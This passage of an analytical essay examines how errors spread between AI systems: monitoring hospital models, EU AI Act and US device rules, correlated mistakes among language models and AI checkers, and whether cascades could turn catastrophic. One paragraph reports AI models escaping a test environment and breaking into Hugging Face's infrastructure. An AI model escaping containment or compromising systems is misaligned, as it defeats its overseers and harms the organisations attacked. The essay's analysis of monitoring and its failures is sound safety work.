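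That information then has to travel with the data, as a mark on each record that a model has influenced. The marks can make a model's effect much quicker to detect. Suppose the family doctors' model selects 200 of the 2,000 discharged patients for visits. Without the visits, 80 of these 200 would have been readmitted, and the visits prevent 20 of those readmissions. The rate among the marked patients falls from 40% to 30%, a drop of 2.9 standard errors in the first month. The hospital could therefore detect the change in just over a month instead of four. To learn the old rate of 40%, the doctors would have to run their model on records from before it went live.

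Marks tend to disappear when someone exports or averages the data, and they don't help when software has influenced a market price for everybody. They also raise privacy problems, because a mark showing that a model flagged someone as a suicide risk is itself sensitive health information. Vendors may object, since a competitor with enough marked records could work out roughly how the model chooses patients.

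The downstream organisation should monitor its inputs and outcomes as well as its model's accuracy, because a change in who the model is applied to can look like a fault in the model. Vanderbilt used a model of suicide risk and tracked how many patients it had to screen for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. The monthly figure was typically 19 in the first year, but it jumped in February 2021 and was typically 136 afterwards. It rose because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, not because the model had deteriorated. Among the original group, the figure was still 22. Davis and colleagues found the explanation because the same institution ran the model and decided who it covered. A company that received only the scores would have seen what looked like a sudden collapse in the model's performance.

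Monitoring inputs alone wouldn't reveal a changed link like the one in the kidney patients' records, while monitoring outcomes detects problems slowly and doesn't identify their cause. Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. A hospital that checks 50 independent measures every month at a threshold of two standard errors should expect about two false alarms a month, compared with one every seven months at three standard errors. Davis and colleagues add that a shift in the inputs may not justify changing the model unless it affects accuracy enough to matter to patients. Doctors and nurses may also notice that a tool is failing before it shows in the statistics, so they need an easy way to report it.

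Small organisations take longer to detect errors. A hospital with 200 discharges a month would need more than three years to detect the drop in readmissions. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could monitor together through health information exchanges, which already move records between institutions. If four hospitals with 2,000 patients each had all seen the same drop, their pooled data would show it in about a month. But if only one of the four had been affected, pooling would halve that hospital's signal, from 1.5 standard errors to 0.75. A shared monitoring service should therefore analyse each hospital's data separately as well as the pooled data.

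A comparison with unaffected cases helps to separate an upstream model's influence from that of a mild winter or a new drug. The best comparison is a holdout set or deliberate random noise, but a monitoring team often has to use a similar hospital in an area where doctors don't use the model. Chance affects both hospitals, so with a comparison hospital of equal size, reaching three standard errors takes eight months instead of four. The comparison hospital may also have models of its own. A shop's natural comparison is a competitor's sales data, which it can't normally get.

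Notices of model changes can shorten the wait. A useful notice gives the date, the version, the people or products covered, and the recorded quantities that might change. According to Davis and colleagues, the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator shows users a banner about recent updates and asks for feedback. If the family doctors had sent the hospital such a notice, its staff could have planned one test of readmissions from that date instead of checking dozens of measures every month. A threshold of two standard errors would then be reasonable, and the test would need 3,600 patients, or less than two months of data.

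Notices don't reach undeclared consumers, and an organisation can't announce a change that its own vendor made silently. Commercial secrecy makes such silent changes common. Davis and colleagues report that vendors may document their training methods poorly and that licences may forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain a model. The hospital may then know that a model has drifted but only be able to switch it off. Some details are better kept private for security. Neumann and Singh point out that publishing a system's safety instructions could help attackers get around them, and they suggest controlled disclosure.

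For companies that set prices, the main obstacle is competition law. A shop that tells its rivals its software will raise prices on Monday may help them coordinate, and sharing such plans is illegal in many countries. It would be safer to send the notice through an independent body, after the price change, and without giving the change's direction or size. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the US Justice Department would let the rental software company RealPage train its models on landlords' private data only if the data were at least 12 months old. That delay makes collusion harder, but data that old is useless for an early warning.

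Finally, organisations should report incidents that cross between them, even when they can't prove the cause. A report can reveal a rare and severe failure that would never show up in an average, and a central body that receives reports from both organisations can connect them. Reports don't help with a slow shift that has no identifiable victim. Fear of liability also discourages reporting, particularly when another organisation's system may be partly to blame. A report should therefore list the sources of the data involved as well as the system that made the last decision.

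### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its relevant duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure, and safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. The Act does not list retail pricing, house valuation, stock ordering or share trading as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must prevent feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs, or at least keep that risk as low as they can. This rule fits a system that disturbs its own inputs, but not a mortality model that a company trains once on records altered by another organisation's kidney model. It is also unclear whether a model that its owner refits once a year "continues to learn".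 A broader sentence in the same article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors in their environment, especially errors from interaction with people or other systems. That could cover altered records, but developers don't yet have a technical standard for complying with it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

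Article 72 comes closest to requiring somebody to look for an error cascade. It requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to monitor the system after release. This must include its interaction with other AI systems "where relevant", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, which reproduces the amended text. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page extends this to other devices and software. The article doesn't specify whether two systems "interact" if one only changes the data that the other reads. It also relies on data that the system's users "may" provide, and it exempts sensitive operational data held by police forces, so monitoring might miss a loop between patrols and crime records. The European Commission has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring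 plans by 2 September 2027, which would be a good place to define "interaction".

Most of these duties don't bind anyone yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 15, for uses such as credit, hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
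| Article 15, for medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports | Formally since 2 August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those start on the dates above |
| Article 55, on incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

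Even after those dates, a system already in use will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the full amending text, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it, so that the provider gets the information it needs to comply. No such agreement would cover the family doctors in the earlier example, because they supply nothing to the hospital's readmission model.

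The amendment also lets organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to look for bias when this is strictly necessary, and it specifically covers cases where a system's outputs influence later inputs. But they may not pass that data to anyone else. A bank could use its sensitive data to check for a biased loop in its own lending, but could not combine it with another bank's to find a loop that runs through both.

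### Reporting an incident that began elsewhere

Article 73 will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. It is 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. A reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm is enough to require a report.

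The word "indirectly" is broad enough to cover an error cascade, but somebody has to recognise the connection first. The maker of the kidney model has no reason to link it with a death on a ward that never used it. The maker of the mortality model might hear of the death, but its investigation could find that the software was accurate and trained on genuine records. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, while deaths and injuries fall under separate medical-device law.

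The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in 2025 and does not appear to have finalised it. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. This broad definition would help reveal some cascades, but it could also apply to a model whose accuracy seems to fall only because doctors are acting on its warnings.

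An incident in July 2026 has already tested reporting between companies. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Errors that spread through altered records are harder for any reporting rule to cover because, unlike this break-in, they may have no identifiable source or victim.

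### US medical-device rules and the remaining gaps

In the United States, a hospital must tell both the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer within 10 working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report to the agency. The EU's AI Act will also require organisations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider about serious incidents. Under both rules, reports go to the maker of the system that staff were using, but a cascade may have started in a different system.

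US manufacturers can also ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes to a model, including how they will test each update. Such a plan makes a manufacturer's own updates more predictable, but it doesn't cover changes that other organisations' models make to the data. Some hospital software also falls outside the legal definition of a device, including certain tools that let doctors check the basis for a recommendation.

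Neither set of rules requires an organisation to warn the people who read its data that a model has begun to change it, or to mark the affected records. The EU's Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but the minimum period is six months. A company that trains a model on last year's hospital records could therefore ask for the logs and find that the hospital has already deleted them.

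The easiest of these gaps to fill would be the lack of a public register of when models start, change and stop being used. The register would require disclosing no patient data and few commercial secrets, and a team that found a strange shift in its records could look up what else had changed that month.

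## Judging whether such cascades could become catastrophic

How much effort to put into preventing errors from spreading between AI systems depends on how much harm they could do. The harm described so far is mostly lost money, misdirected patrols and worse predictions, though some patients also lost treatment they needed. A catastrophe here means much greater harm, such as thousands of deaths or millions of people losing electricity for weeks.

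The argument that an error cascade could cause a catastrophe has five premises:

1. Many important systems read the same few shared variables.
2. Their errors point the same way.
3. Their collective influence is stronger than whatever normally makes errors fade.
4. The error spreads faster than people detect it.
5. The human and physical backstops fail.

A sudden disaster requires all five premises to be true at once. One can't estimate each probability separately and multiply them, because a single cause can make several premises true. If the same AI model runs both the trading agents and the software that checks them, one flaw can push the agents' errors in the same direction and also stop the software from catching them.

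### How many systems read the same variable

Hundreds of automated systems often read the same prices and forecasts, and these systems may also run on similar AI models. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expected a small number of similar models to power many AI agents, because few developers can afford to train the most advanced models. They also noted that new developers had begun to match the best models at lower cost, which would weaken this trend.

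The main objection to the claim that such cascades could become catastrophic is that most shared variables are local. A wrong house valuation in Austin has no obvious way to affect a hospital in Glasgow. Only a few variables, such as electricity prices, interest rates and weather forecasts, reach several essential services at once. The concern therefore applies to those variables, and regulators could start with them.

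### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, when random choice would give 33%. On a second set, they did so 42% of the time, when random choice would give 13%. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

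*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

Those figures describe what models answer when they are wrong, but not how often they are all wrong together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and every model failed the same 17, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2.3%, so a company that tests its models two at a time may underestimate how often they all fail. But 17 problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by all 67 models.

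The most relevant evidence for a shared price comes from numerical forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation for human forecasters is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

Suppose 100 firms each forecast demand with a typical error of 10%, and the market price reflects their average forecast. If the correlation between any two firms' errors is $\rho$, the typical error of the average is

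$$10\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{99}{100}\,\rho}$$

If 100 firms each make an estimate with a typical error of 10%, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 1% when their errors are independent. That rises to 4.6% at a correlation of 0.2, as with human forecasters, and to 8.8% at 0.77, where the average is only slightly more accurate than one firm's estimate.

Real firms probably differ more than these tests suggest. Every model in the tests answered the same questions, whereas firms give their models their own data and instructions. Many deployed systems, including most of the hospital models and stock formulas discussed earlier, aren't language models at all. The evidence for this premise is strong for language models that do the same task with the same information, but it weakens as their tasks and data diverge.

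### Why a second AI check may add little

Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of the errors in a set of records, and a second checker with the same miss rate then checks the same records. If the two make mistakes independently, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of the errors get past both. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% get past both.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers' miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

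$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two checks that each miss 10% of errors would both miss 6% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 openly available models to judge true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25. At that level, both checks would miss about 3% of errors, so the example is pessimistic for checks of that kind, though 3% is still three times the rate for independent checks. They add that the correlation may be higher when one model checks text that another model wrote.

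Kim and colleagues found a 60% chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That figure is unrelated to the 60% in the example.

Buying the second checker from a different company helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly. Accuracy matters as much as independence, so better models can share fewer mistakes even if their remaining mistakes are more alike. For example, two checkers that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.4, would both miss about 2%, which is better than the less accurate pair with a correlation of 0.25.

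Adding more checkers soon stops helping if they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine AI judges with the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. By the standard formula, the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three datasets. When all nine AI judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

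A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if it makes different mistakes from the first. A person who overlooks 30% of errors, for reasons unrelated to the AI's, would leave 3% undetected after the first AI check, half as many as the second AI in the example. This advantage shrinks if the person reads a record less carefully after seeing that the AI approved it. Marwala similarly argues in the opinion article *The Invisible Handshake* (United Nations University, 2026) that people who pass one model's answer to another for a second opinion get an illusion of independent validation, because the second model tends to build on the first one's assumptions.

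An organisation can test two checkers for shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues present each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. The test gives only a minimum number of shared mistakes, because it misses cases where both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one.

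### Whether errors grow before they fade

Hammond and colleagues used 100 BuzzFeed news articles to illustrate how errors build up along a chain. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article eight times, each time from the previous version and in a new style, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%, an average loss of only about 6% per rewrite.

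The experiment shows that small losses add up when nobody returns to the original, but not that errors amplify themselves, since a question also becomes unanswerable when a rewrite leaves out a fact. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and a newsroom could stop the decline by giving every rewriter the original article.

Measured responses in feedback loops are mostly reassuring. The estimated gain for Zillow's valuations is below 1, so errors shrink each time they pass through the loop, although researchers disagree about how much overvaluation remains. Mathematical models can produce chaos when collective influence is strong enough, but Hammond and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems of early 2025.

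A loop can be dangerous without running away, however. At a gain of 0.9, a lasting error still grows tenfold. Physical systems also have limits, such as the load at which a power line disconnects, and an error that pushes a system past its limit does damage even if the error would later have faded. In systems with little spare capacity, the premise is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds.

### Normal accidents

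After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of why safeguards fail. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a tightly coupled process must also finish within a certain time once it has started. By that test, hospitals are tightly coupled, but most other healthcare organisations aren't.

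Perrow was particularly sceptical of adding backup devices, because each one makes the system more complex and can encourage people to take more risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A second AI checker could also do harm if managers respond by cutting human review.

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applied normal accident theory to AI and concluded that a normal accident is only a matter of time. It described AI systems as already complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few passed their output to other models. The paper predicted that this would change, and teams of AI agents now exchange output routinely. But "a matter of time" covers very different risks. An accident with a 10% chance each year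 becomes more likely than not within seven years, while one with a 0.1% chance takes about 700 years to reach that point.

The strongest reply to Perrow is that engineers can change the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts his criticism of backup devices but calls his conclusion too pessimistic, because it overlooks other ways to make systems safer. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how sectors interact, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. People can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

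Dulac and colleagues are equally critical of researchers who cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control as proof that good organisations can run dangerous, complex systems safely. They argue that those systems are fairly simple and loosely coupled, and that a carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather.

I find their case against Perrow convincing for a system that somebody designs as a whole, such as a hospital's software or a stock exchange. It's weaker for a market price, because no authority decides which programs may read it or how far apart they must act. Loose coupling also helps only if somebody notices the error before it spreads. Hospital records change slowly, but a hospital may still need months to detect the change, as in the readmission example, and retraining can hide it altogether.

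### Sudden disaster and slow decline

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The decisive route is an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal. The accumulative route is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

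Error cascades fit the accumulative route better, and Kasirzadeh lists them among the ways disruptions can grow. But in the paper's main scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment weaken governments and markets before the final shock, a deliberate cyberattack on power grids on three continents. Errors make the crisis worse but don't start it, so the scenario doesn't show that an error cascade could cause a collapse on its own.

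The premises matter differently in a sudden disaster and a slow decline:

| Premise | Sudden disaster | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Few shared variables | Needed | Helps, but separate errors in several sectors could also add up |
| Errors in the same direction | Needed | Needed |
| Influence stronger than damping | Needed, at least until the error crosses a physical limit | Not needed, since a lasting error is enough |
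| Spread faster than detection | Needed | Speed isn't needed, but the damage must go unrecognised |
| Failed backstops | All must fail together | They can weaken one at a time |

In hiring, harm can build up without spreading fast. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and similar judgements by separate models are not a cascade. But a person whom every model wrongly rejects gains no experience, and a later model may count that gap against them.

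Kasirzadeh answers two objections to the accumulative view. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the global disruption from COVID-19 showed. That example supports both sides, because the disruption spread within weeks but did not cause a permanent collapse. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small, interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies that watch each sector and share what they find. This is sensible, but the paper doesn't specify how much damage would be too much. Without a threshold, it's hard to say what evidence would count against the accumulative view.

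### The case against catastrophe

Errors often cancel, as they do for the 100 forecasting firms when their errors are independent, and as they partly did for two of the tools in the simulated clinic. Outcomes can also counteract a prediction, as with the navigation app. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why these ordinary effects would fail in an important system, and correlation between models is only part of the explanation.

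Institutions also learn from failures. US regulators changed the trading rules after the 2010 crash, China quickly withdrew its badly designed market halts, and Scotland's health service planned for the effect of its old risk score on its data. But the first two corrections followed dramatic failures with obvious causes, and Scotland's team already knew about the effect. These examples don't show how institutions would respond to a slow error that nobody had traced to a model.

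Markets have recovered from their best-known cascades, within the hour in 2010 and within days after the false story about United Airlines. In both cases, the companies behind the shares were unharmed, so buyers had reason to return once they understood the mistake. If an error causes a patient to miss a treatment or farmers not to plant a crop, discovering it later doesn't undo the harm.

The record so far contains no catastrophe of this kind. Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI had not yet had calamitous outcomes, though they did mention a man in India who starved after an automated system denied him food rations. Their statement is too old to establish that this is still true in 2026, and the absence of a known case is weaker evidence than it seems. Sixteen years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 17%. AI systems have also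 changed so much that the early years are a poor guide to today's risk. A count of near misses would be more useful, but hospitals and companies rarely trace an error across organisations, so many near misses would go uncounted.

The argument that cascades are unlikely to become catastrophic is more convincing for sudden disasters, which a single effective safeguard can prevent, than for slow damage, which can continue even while markets recover and dashboards look normal.

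### Rating a system

Anyone responsible for a system can score its worst plausible cascade from 1 to 3 on five questions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of the shared variable | One organisation or town | A region or an industry | An essential service for millions |
| Combined gain | A lasting error at most doubles | It grows up to tenfold | It grows further, swings ever wider, or nobody knows |
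| Speed | People can stop it before it does harm | Detection and harm come at about the same time | Harm comes first |
| Reversibility | Full repair within days | Slow or costly repair, with some permanent harm | Many deaths, or damage that lasts for years |
| Independence of backstops | An effective one uses neither the affected data nor similar models | Backstops share some data or models | All depend on the same data or models |

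A sudden disaster requires all five conditions to be bad at once, so the lowest score matters most, and an average would obscure it. The 2010 crash, for example, scores 3 for speed but 1 for reversibility, because prices recovered and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. For a slow decline, the question about speed changes to whether anyone would recognise the damage, and a moderate gain is no longer reassuring.

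The cut-offs are rough, and nobody has tested them against real accidents. An unknown gain is scored as 3 to give the owner a reason to measure it.

### A scenario: electric cars and the power grid

This scenario and its numbers are invented. A country has 2 million electric cars that charge at home, each drawing 7 kilowatts. Software from several companies schedules the charging for the cheapest hours. On a normal evening, 5% of the cars are charging at 6 p.m., drawing a total of 0.7 gigawatts.

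One day, a widely used AI weather forecast predicts strong wind for the evening, and the expected power price for 6 p.m. drops. The companies' programs all respond the same way, so 30% of the cars start charging at 6 p.m. and draw 4.2 gigawatts. The wind doesn't arrive. The grid operator relied on the same forecast and holds only 2 gigawatts in reserve, but the cars alone need 3.5 gigawatts more than usual. The live price jumps and all the chargers stop together. The price falls and they start again, so demand swings back and forth.

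| | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 3 | The whole country uses the grid |
| Combined gain | 3 | The chargers switch together, and nobody has measured the gain |
| Speed | 3 | Chargers react in seconds and operators in minutes |
| Reversibility | 2 | Power returns within days, but some people who rely on medical equipment may die |
| Independence of backstops | 1 | Automatic switches cut off some areas when the grid's frequency falls, without using prices or forecasts |

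The automatic switches would probably limit this to local blackouts, but an independent backstop can still be inadequate. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada then lost power, in some areas for up to four days. If the switches failed on that scale, the lowest score in the table would be the 2 for reversibility. The blackout would become a catastrophe only if it also lasted for weeks, for instance because the swings had destroyed large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

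Hammond and colleagues cite 2019 research in which coordinated misinformation about energy use could destabilise a grid and even cause blackouts. That was a deliberate attack, but chargers would respond the same way to an accidental price error.

The cheapest protection is to make the systems less dependent on each other. If each charger waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the 4.2 gigawatts of demand arrive at 0.42 gigawatts a minute, which gives operators time to respond. British rules already require a random delay of about that length in new home chargers. The grid operator could also set its reserve using a forecast from a different model, after checking how often the two forecasts are wrong on the same days.

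The danger can also build slowly. Suppose automated bidding keeps power prices 5% too low for ten years. No switches would trip and no alarms would sound, but some reserve power stations would lose money and close. If the same charging error then occurred, the grid might have 1 gigawatt of reserve instead of 2. The grid operator could detect the loss of reserve early by counting planned closures, which doesn't depend on any of the models involved.
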